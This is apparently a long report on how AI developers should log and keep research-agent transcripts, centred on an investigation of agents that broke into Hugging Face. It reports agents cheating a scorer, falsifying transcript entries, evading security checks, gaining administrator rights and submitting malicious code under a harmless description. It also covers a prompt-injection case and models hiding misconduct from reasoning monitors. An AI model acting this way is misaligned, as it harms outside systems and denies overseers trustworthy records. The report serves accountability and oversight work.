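The transcripts METR received gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead looked for points where an agent had seen the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between.

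They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is in stretches without any. Recording a timestamp with each action would have taken a few bytes and made it unnecessary to estimate the times.

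The record was also incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and 13. Some transcripts end too early, and resets of the agents' workspaces erased parts of others. A script that one agent had started was still posting to the board about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. Agents also exchanged some information outside the board, though METR thinks this was a small share.

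Agents may have tampered with the transcripts that remained. METR reports that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and that all of the falsified entries were easy to notice. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither organization explains the difference. METR also can't rule out subtler changes that its searches missed.

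The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents gained wide control over the systems running the server. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way, since they had little reason to. A log that reveals later changes would have been better evidence than this judgment about motives.

The AI models that read the transcripts introduced their own errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model that summarized the episode failed to describe this plainly as deceptive.

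The investigators tried to check the AI readers' analysis by hand, but it ran to well over a thousand pages. One model they used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any. METR's broad findings draw on many transcripts and several methods, so they deserve more trust than its individual anecdotes.

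### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI limited what the outside team could investigate. The company chose the dates, and the agreed questions left out the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the security damage and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report.

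METR acknowledges that it depends on companies to invite it in and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. Readers have to take this partly on trust, because they can't see the passages that OpenAI removed.

Forlini criticizes OpenAI's report for leaving out the agents' prompt. METR says the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge whether the prompt encouraged the agents to worry about the scorer.

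Even so, the investigation improved when the team pushed for more access. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but agreed to two more, and the last provided most of the evidence. If the team had published after the first visit, it would have relied on a small set of records that OpenAI had chosen. Keeping good records does little for outside accountability if investigators can't choose which ones to read.

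### What developers should log and keep

Before this incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had set out what investigators would need. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how a developer trained and built the agent, contextual factors come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors come from how it handled information and chose its actions. The paper then identifies which records could reveal each cause.

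In one of their examples, those records aren't public. Researchers reported in 2025 that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. The assistant may have mistaken the email's instructions for a user's request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public evidence fits both explanations, and the model's written reasoning might have helped decide between them.

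Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. The Hugging Face investigation in effect tested much of what they recommend.

| Recommended record | What happened in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Time of each action | The transcripts lacked it, and METR had to estimate it |
| Identifiers for users, sessions and components | Agents chose their own names on the board, and METR matched them to transcripts |
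| Prompts | METR summarized the instructions, but OpenAI's report omits the prompt |
| Reasoning, actions and tool results | OpenAI supplied them for about 1,300 agents, with some pieces missing |
| State of each tool before, during and after use | OpenAI copied the message board a week after the attack had ended |
| Access to the same model, for rerunning events | OpenAI had deactivated the main model, and METR could not query it |

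In the last row, safety conflicts with investigation. OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model as a precaution, which also stopped the investigators from testing how it would behave under slightly different conditions. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programs for such cases, including work on the developer's premises. METR had this kind of access to the transcripts, but OpenAI did not extend it to the model.

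They also distinguish between what a developer should report and what it should keep. An incident report can contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full versions for investigators who ask for them. This limits how many people see sensitive research, but someone could still steal the full logs.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation requires it. They cite Anthropic's rules for customer data as a model. At the time, the company kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, even before anyone has reported an incident.

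The Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in basing log retention on the type of task. A developer would probably have classed a hacking test as risky and kept its logs for longer. But the trace from May 8 came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, which doesn't look risky. Under a 30-day default, that transcript would have been deleted by early June unless a monitor had flagged the agent's attempt to reach the internet. A rule based on the type of task therefore needs a second trigger for longer retention, based on what the agent did.

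### Reasoning that agents don't write down

The Hugging Face transcripts were unusually easy to interpret because the agents wrote openly about cheating. METR searched for agents that planned to shape their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. Investigators can't count on such openness in every case, and Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

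Training can also make a model less open about its plans. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide their misconduct. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which may help explain why the agents didn't expect the scorer to read theirs. Agents trained differently might produce less revealing transcripts.

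If an agent writes that it plans to cheat and then does so, the written plan and the recorded actions support each other. The absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the agent had none. When a model writes down little of its reasoning, investigators have to infer its purpose from what it did, in what order, and when, so gaps in the records of its actions and their timing will hinder an investigation more than they did in this case.

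## Debugging, repeating experiments and training later models

Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are rare, so developers more often use research records to find out why a run failed, to repeat an experiment or to train a model. These uses require different records, kept for different lengths of time.

### Tracing a failure to one step

The error message at the end of a failed run often reveals little about the cause. An agent might misread its assignment at step 3, spend 40 steps writing code for the wrong task and fail a test at step 50. To prevent a repeat, a developer has to find the misreading at step 3.

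In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the target of this search, which they call the decisive error. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if correcting the agent's action there would make the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the run continuing correctly afterwards. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the researchers treat the earliest as the cause.

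Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on everyday questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, identifying which agent and step caused each one. They were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers then gave the logs to language models. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time.

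Later systems do better. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, assembled 102 failed runs by coding agents, whose work is closer to a research agent's. Their system uses the failed test to guess where the error began, hides most of the tool output, and lets a model reopen any hidden passage. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact step in 52.0% of runs and came within three steps in 65.7%, while the best earlier methods found the exact step in 30.4%. The researchers kept only runs that failed exactly one test, so messier failures are probably harder to trace. To check their labels, they corrected the labeled step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded.

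Models used to find the error in an agent's failed run tend to pick a step that comes too late. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts look worse than the wrong click that led to them.

Exact-step scores probably understate how useful these tools are. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that some runs have several plausible failure points, and that many of a model's apparent misses were later steps in the same chain of errors. A developer can start at one of those later steps and read backward to find the original error.

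### Records that debugging needs

Debugging an agent requires a record of its inputs as well as its outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failed runs in full, including everything each agent received. One of their methods identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs with the complete record, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the description of the system's setup. Letting the method rerun the system from suspect steps raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than from keeping the inputs.

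*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests which parts of the record matter. In its artificial office tasks, an agent picks the wrong reference early on, and a later step uses it to update the wrong file. Five models given the full record found the original mistake in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. When given only metadata, such as the type, order and status of each event, they still noticed nearly every failure but located at most 0.5% of the original mistakes. Zhu and Pu then removed one kind of information at a time from the records of a subset of 144 faults.

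| What the models could read | Share of mistakes located, across five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3% to 100% |
| Everything except tool inputs and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
| Everything except the registry of references and retrieved documents | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Everything except the agent's decision | 0% |
| Only tool activity, final checks and error status | 0% |

The zero for missing decisions is partly due to the study's design. Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that become identical once the decision is hidden, so no model could have reliably told them apart. But the same pattern appears in natural failures. On 218 of Chen and colleagues' runs, the five models located 9.6% to 24.3% of the decisive errors with the content visible and none with it redacted. The scores with the content visible may be low partly because the researchers cut long requests to 3,000 characters.

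The text most useful for debugging is therefore also attractive to a thief. A developer that strips it from the logs will still learn that runs are failing, but will struggle to find out why.

For research agents, the final write-up is an especially poor substitute for the logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that run AI experiments and write papers about them. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half of them containing the flaw, and asked a language model to spot it. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, so natural ones may be harder to spot.

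One of the four flaws is using test results to choose which experiment to report, when they should serve only as a final check. Luo and colleagues gave the system AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments, arranged so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time. When the test results agreed with the training and validation results, it never chose the worst candidate. An auditor can detect this flaw only by comparing the reported experiment with the ones the agent rejected. A developer that deletes failed experiments as soon as a run ends therefore loses evidence of how the agent chose the one it reported.

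A few hundred transcripts are enough to give a developer an overview of which kinds of failure are common. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes an earlier project, MAST, that sorted failures in more than 1,600 transcripts into 14 types. These fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that random samples of 50 transcripts from 3,211 failed runs contained every broad category of failure and 81% of its 26 specific types. Samples of 500 contained 95% of the types, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%.

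How long to keep a transcript for debugging depends on when someone notices the problem. A failed test shows up at once, and the transcript is little needed after the bug is fixed. Leaked test data can go unnoticed until a later result contradicts the first. These studies didn't measure such delays, but a developer can shorten them by auditing runs as they finish, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

### Repeating an experiment

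Repeating an experiment means running the same program on the same data. To do this, the developer needs the version of the code, the version of the data, the configuration, the random seed and the environment. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The environment includes the software libraries and the type and number of chips.

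These take up very little space, apart from the data and any software that is no longer available elsewhere. An identifier is enough to specify a version of the code or data, as long as the developer keeps that version somewhere. If an agent downloads text from a website that later changes, the developer needs a saved copy of the original text.

The code itself is essential because an agent's description of it may be wrong. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, an agent trained a model on data it had made up and wrote in the logs that it did so for faster prototyping. In another, the agent used only part of the supplied dataset. Neither of the resulting papers mentioned the change, so anyone who followed them would have run a different experiment.

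Even with all five records, the results of a repeated experiment may not match the original to the last digit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that one common step in training adds numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. A common workaround takes 40% more arithmetic. Researchers rarely need an exact match, since a finding that disappears with a tiny rounding difference isn't reliable. These records are worth keeping for as long as anyone relies on the result, which can be years. They contain the method but little of the reasoning that led to it.

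### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Rerunning the agent that designed an experiment is much harder than rerunning the experiment. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

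A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight saying "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost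 equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the text from that token.

Recording the seed isn't enough to repeat a run exactly, because a seed fixes the random draws but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also matter, and that the problem is worst in models that reason at length, where an early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

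Agents create more opportunities for two runs to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs on coding tasks and found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation in scores between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), scoring only one run per question changed the ranking of four models 29.3% of the time.

Reruns still have a lot in common. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs on 19 tasks and found that agents reliably picked the same tools in the same order. They varied the details they passed to those tools, but this made no significant difference to success. The details may matter more in research, where one might be an experiment's learning rate. A rerun can show how an agent typically approaches a problem, but it is poor evidence of why an earlier agent chose a particular value.

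Exact repetition is possible if the developer prepares for it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for an improved version, which also works above temperature zero if each request has its own seed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which adds overhead mainly to the requests that need exact repetition.

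Deleting transcripts and regenerating them later is still impractical. The developer would have to keep the same model and feed it the same tool results at every step. In Wang and colleagues' coding runs, tool results made up 74.9% of the text. Unless every tool could reproduce its output exactly, a developer with runs like these would still have to store about three quarters of the text.

| Record | Can the developer regenerate it? |
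|---|---|
| Loss curves and test scores | Yes, to within small differences, by repeating the experiment |
| Checkpoints | Yes, at the cost of training again |
| Downloaded data | Only if the source still offers the same version |
| Code, configuration and seed | No, though another agent could write a program for the same purpose |
| Chain of thought and the sequence of decisions | No, unless the developer prepared for exact repetition |
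| Action times, messages from other agents and replies from outside services | No |

### Storing a run or paying for it again

Wang and colleagues' coding runs averaged 51.7 steps of 5,568 characters, or about 288 kilobytes of text at one byte per character. Storing one run for a year costs about $0.00007 at the two cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, so a dollar would store about 14,000 runs for a year. Wang and colleagues cite a cost of nearly a dollar to rerun an agent on such a task. On these costs alone, a developer should keep a transcript if there is more than a 1 in 14,000 chance each year that someone will need it. A rerun also yields a different transcript, which strengthens the case for keeping the original.

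Checkpoints can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a one-terabyte checkpoint would cost $100 to recreate. Storing it costs $240 a year, so the developer should delete it and keep the means to repeat the experiment. Neither calculation includes the risk of theft.

### How transcripts become training data

A transcript is already close to the form that training requires, since it pairs what an agent saw with what it wrote next. To teach a new model by imitation, a developer:

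1. collects finished runs and attaches an outcome to each, such as a test result or a score;
2. removes the runs that failed or broke the rules;
3. marks the agent's own reasoning and tool calls as the text to learn, and treats the tool results as context;
4. adjusts the new model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the marked text in the same situation.

Training a model to imitate successful runs requires their full text, including any reasoning the new model should learn. The developer can delete these logs after training, though it may want them for the next model. They will probably become less useful as agents improve, because there is little point in training a model to imitate a weaker one.

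Reinforcement learning makes less use of old transcripts. The model attempts a task several times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The attempts should come from the model in its current state. If they come from an older version, the developer can correct for the difference by weighting each token:

weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

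A token that the old model gave a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives 0.2 would count double. To calculate this, the developer needs either the old probabilities, which an ordinary transcript doesn't contain, or the old model's weights.

Even small differences between the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them can disrupt reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on math problems using software that rounded numbers slightly differently when writing answers than when learning from them. The model's rewards collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab used weighting to correct for the difference, or made the arithmetic identical in both stages. Transcripts from a model several months old would differ from the current model's behavior by much more than rounding. For reinforcement learning, a developer therefore gains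 more from keeping the tasks, the starting files and the scorer than from keeping old attempts.

### Training monitors on failed runs

Failed runs are of little use for imitation, but they can help build monitors that watch other agents. AgenTracer is a small model that locates the step where a run went wrong. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,500 failed transcripts with the faulty steps labeled. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 27 minutes per failure, so labeling that many by hand at the same rate would take more than 1,100 hours. AgenTracer's developers instead planted errors in runs and replayed failed ones with corrections, so that they knew which step caused the failure.

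*FALAT* (2026) compares AgenTracer with larger models on Zhang and colleagues' set of failures. Judging by its figures, AgenTracer found the exact step in about 37% of failures from automatically generated systems and 24% from a hand-built one. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest general model in the comparison, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. Training on 2,500 transcripts thus made AgenTracer, which has 8 billion parameters, about as accurate as a leading general model of 2025. FALAT's own method did better than both, scoring 46.0% and 29.1%, by tracing how each step depended on earlier ones.

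Labels may not be necessary. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues built a system called SOAP from transcripts known only to have failed. It passes every step through an open-weight model and records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in these numbers describe ordinary behavior. A step that fits a chosen set of the patterns poorly gets a high error score. SOAP then adjusts the score of each step i:

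adjusted score(i) = score(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much each draws on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The method therefore assigns a wrong click some of the blame for the failed attempts to recover that follow it.

On failures from the hand-built system, SOAP found the right step 34.5% of the time, against 21.8% for the best competing method using the same model. It learned the patterns from about 17 unlabeled transcripts. But the test set contained 29 transcripts, and the researchers used labels on another fifth of the data to choose SOAP's settings. On the largest dataset, with more than 1,100 test transcripts, the gain was only about two percentage points.

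Once SOAP has extracted the patterns, it doesn't need the original transcripts, so a developer could delete the transcripts and keep the monitor. However, switching to a different model for reading the steps would mean extracting the patterns from transcripts again.

### Learning to cheat from successful runs

Choosing training examples by outcome can teach a model to cheat, because cheating often produces a good outcome. OpenAI saw the same effect in reinforcement learning, where rewarding a model for copying a hidden library made similar behavior more likely.

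Suppose agents cheated in 100 of a developer's 1,000 runs. All 100 of those runs passed the final test, as did 270 of the 900 honest runs. If the developer trains only on runs that passed, 100 of the 370 training examples will contain cheating, so the filter raises the share of such runs from 10% to 27%.

An audit before training would help, but only if the auditor can see enough. With only the papers, Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 47% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 44% of sound ones. At those rates, the developer would be left with 53 cheating runs and about 150 honest ones, so cheating runs would still make up 26% of the training examples. With logs and code as well, the auditor caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. That would leave about 22 cheating runs and 189 honest ones, reducing the cheating share to 10%.

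The better audit therefore only brings cheating back to its original rate, and it discards 81 honest runs. Luo and colleagues used a fairly cheap model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. Still, a developer that plans to train on its agents' work should keep the logs and code at least until it has chosen the examples. Deleting them earlier and training on the final results would save little and make the cheating hard to find.

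### Secrets in the trained model

Training on research records also puts some of their content into the new model's weights. Language models can memorize passages from their training text and repeat them later, especially passages that appear many times. The same idea often appears in several research records, which makes a model more likely to memorize it.

A model can also reveal a method without quoting anything. If thousands of transcripts show agents filtering data by a secret rule, a model trained on those transcripts may recommend the rule to a customer who asks how to clean a dataset. Software that blocks word-for-word copies of internal documents would miss this. The customer might not realize that the advice was secret, but a competitor could ask such questions to learn secret methods.

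If a model has already been trained on a transcript, deleting the file under a 30-day retention limit doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before that training and retrain without the transcript, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods to remove the information, but it is hard to prove that they have worked.

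At ISL2, the second of five security levels in RAND's framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers not to use highly sensitive insights indiscriminately to train models whose outputs outsiders can see. They say developers should review the risk of any such training, restrict it to models deployed within the same security boundary as the records, and limit it so that the models' outputs don't make a leak beyond that boundary much more likely. The researchers did not measure how often trained models reveal such secrets.

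RAND places the measure at ISL2, which means it considers the measure part of a basic defense against professional hackers working alone. Following it could be difficult, though. A developer that wants its best public model to be good at AI research has a reason to train that model on its own agents' work. Under RAND's measure, the developer would need a separate internal model for the most sensitive records. It would also have to be careful about training the public model on the internal model's answers, since those could reveal the same secrets.

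The internal model would also need strong protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. If the model was trained on the archive, a thief could also learn part of the archive by asking the model questions. A monitor such as AgenTracer is less risky as long as it stays inside the boundary and reports only which step looks wrong, though its weights may still contain traces of the transcripts.

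A developer can contain a leak of this kind only if it knows which models learned from which transcripts, so it also needs a list of the runs that went into each training set. The list can be just run identifiers, which take little space and give away far less than the transcripts if someone steals them. If the developer later decides that a method in some old runs was too sensitive to share, it can use the list to find the models it should keep inside the company.

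## Laws and court orders that require records to be kept

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States specifies how long a developer must keep an internal research agent's transcripts. Some require developers to report incidents or give auditors access, which is hard to do without records. Lawsuits and investigations can directly require a developer to keep files that its own policy would otherwise delete.

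### Logging and incident rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act has explicit logging rules, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that provides the system, and the organization that uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement. AI research isn't on the list, so an agent that designs and runs training experiments normally falls outside the rules. The rules could apply if a company also used the agent to assess its researchers' performance.

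The rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into products, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Six months of logs would have covered the whole Hugging Face incident, because its earliest known trace was 91 days old when OpenAI made the connection. But Article 12 requires a log of events, which need not include the chain of thought that explained the agents' motive.

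Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must document serious incidents, report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and its infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a gap in these duties, which begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

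A developer can also rely on the Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. There are at least three arguments against applying it to the Hugging Face incident. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, though OpenAI never meant to test them there. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not confined to internal research. And the Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model only if its use is purely internal, doesn't affect people's rights and isn't essential to providing a product. An agent that does much of the work on the next product is arguably essential to providing it.

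The exemption therefore looks strongest for an unreleased model running contained experiments, which describes most research agents most of the time, and weakest once an agent reaches other people's systems.

### Reporting deadlines in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. The table draws on the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a summary of New York's RAISE Act by the insurance publisher IRMI, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) for the Illinois law. The Illinois reporting deadlines come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May.

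| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
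| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In California and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. California also requires them to publish how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Developers don't have to hand over transcripts to meet either requirement.

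The laws may not cover some research agents. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

The retention periods in these laws cover documents other than transcripts, so a developer could meet them after deleting every transcript. A California developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the removed information for five years. In Illinois, a developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

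Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and that three of the four require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

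Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR later found that the agents evaded automated security checks and aimed to fool the scorer. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it does less to show a higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest part to prove.

### Why a duty to report creates a need for records

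The report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. But the developer has to work out those reasons first, and in this incident the evidence of deception was in the transcripts. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer without records would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable.

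Suppose a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 25. California's reporting deadline falls on day 40, ten days after the transcripts are deleted. New York's falls on day 28, while the transcripts still exist, but the developer has only three days to read them. METR's team needed six days at OpenAI. Both states let a developer amend its report later, but this helps only if the developer stopped deleting the evidence when it discovered the incident.

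Auditors need older records. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promises that staff will investigate alerts about internal agents, an auditor will want to see the alerts and what staff did about them. If transcripts were deleted after 30 days, an auditor who came once a year would find transcripts from only about 8% of the year.

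Illinois lawmakers anticipated the secrecy problem. The May amendment gave auditors access to everything they reasonably needed, but the developer could require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. According to DLA Piper, the enacted law requires auditors to follow the developer's security protocols.

More duties may follow. New York's Department of Financial Services can add rules, which may include further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in June 2026 that companies report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days. In October a federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must report incidents and fix them immediately.

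### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A legal hold is a duty to stop deleting records because of a lawsuit or investigation. In the best-known AI example, The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that chats users had deleted might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

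OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but the order required the company to keep deleted chats even against users' wishes. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most outside developers who used the models through OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out any retention. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

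District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, after 136 days, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. In a later dispute over evidence, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

A court could treat research agents' records the same way. The federal rule on handing over evidence covers data "stored in any medium", so the law firm Steptoe concludes that a litigant can demand agents' notes like any other record.

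A hold of the same length on all of the hypothetical laboratory's transcripts would undo most of the benefit of a 30-day limit. By the last day of the hold, the laboratory would have 166 days of text instead of 30, or about 3.3 TB instead of 0.6 TB. A thief who broke in that day could take more than five times as much.

### Letters and subpoenas in 2026

In response to the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states asked OpenAI on August 3, 2026, to preserve eleven categories of material. The request directly covers research records, and it includes everything relating to the unreleased model, to earlier intrusions by any OpenAI agent, and to notes that agents left for future versions of themselves. The letter also covers past and current tests of advanced hacking, with no start date.

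The letter warns that OpenAI could face sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit follows, though it isn't a court order. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena that demands answers as well as the preservation of records.

On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, but an unnamed source described their contents, so outsiders can't tell how many agent transcripts they cover.

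Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC went on to demand testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. The agency has also sent such demands to people at other AI companies and plans to seek documents from more organizations. These could include a firm that monitors or tests a laboratory's agents, which would then have to preserve its own copies of the logs. In that case, the laboratory couldn't rely on a contract in which the firm promised to delete them after 30 days.

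### Routine deletion and destroying evidence

A US company may delete records under a standing policy unless it has a duty to keep them. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court said that such policies are common and are created partly to keep information from others, including the government. It added that a manager does nothing wrong by telling employees to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

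Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records, even if nobody has asked it to. If it fails and the loss harms the other side, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before imposing the harshest penalties for losing electronic records, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to the company or deciding the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

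The date the duty to keep records begins can determine which records survive. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote. A company that deleted logs after 30 days, and waited for the letter before it stopped, would have lost records from June 20 to July 3 that it still had on July 20. These would have included records of the agents gaining administrator rights on June 26 and of the alert that staff investigated the next day. The company would then have had to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a lawsuit, even though it knew its agents had broken into another business.

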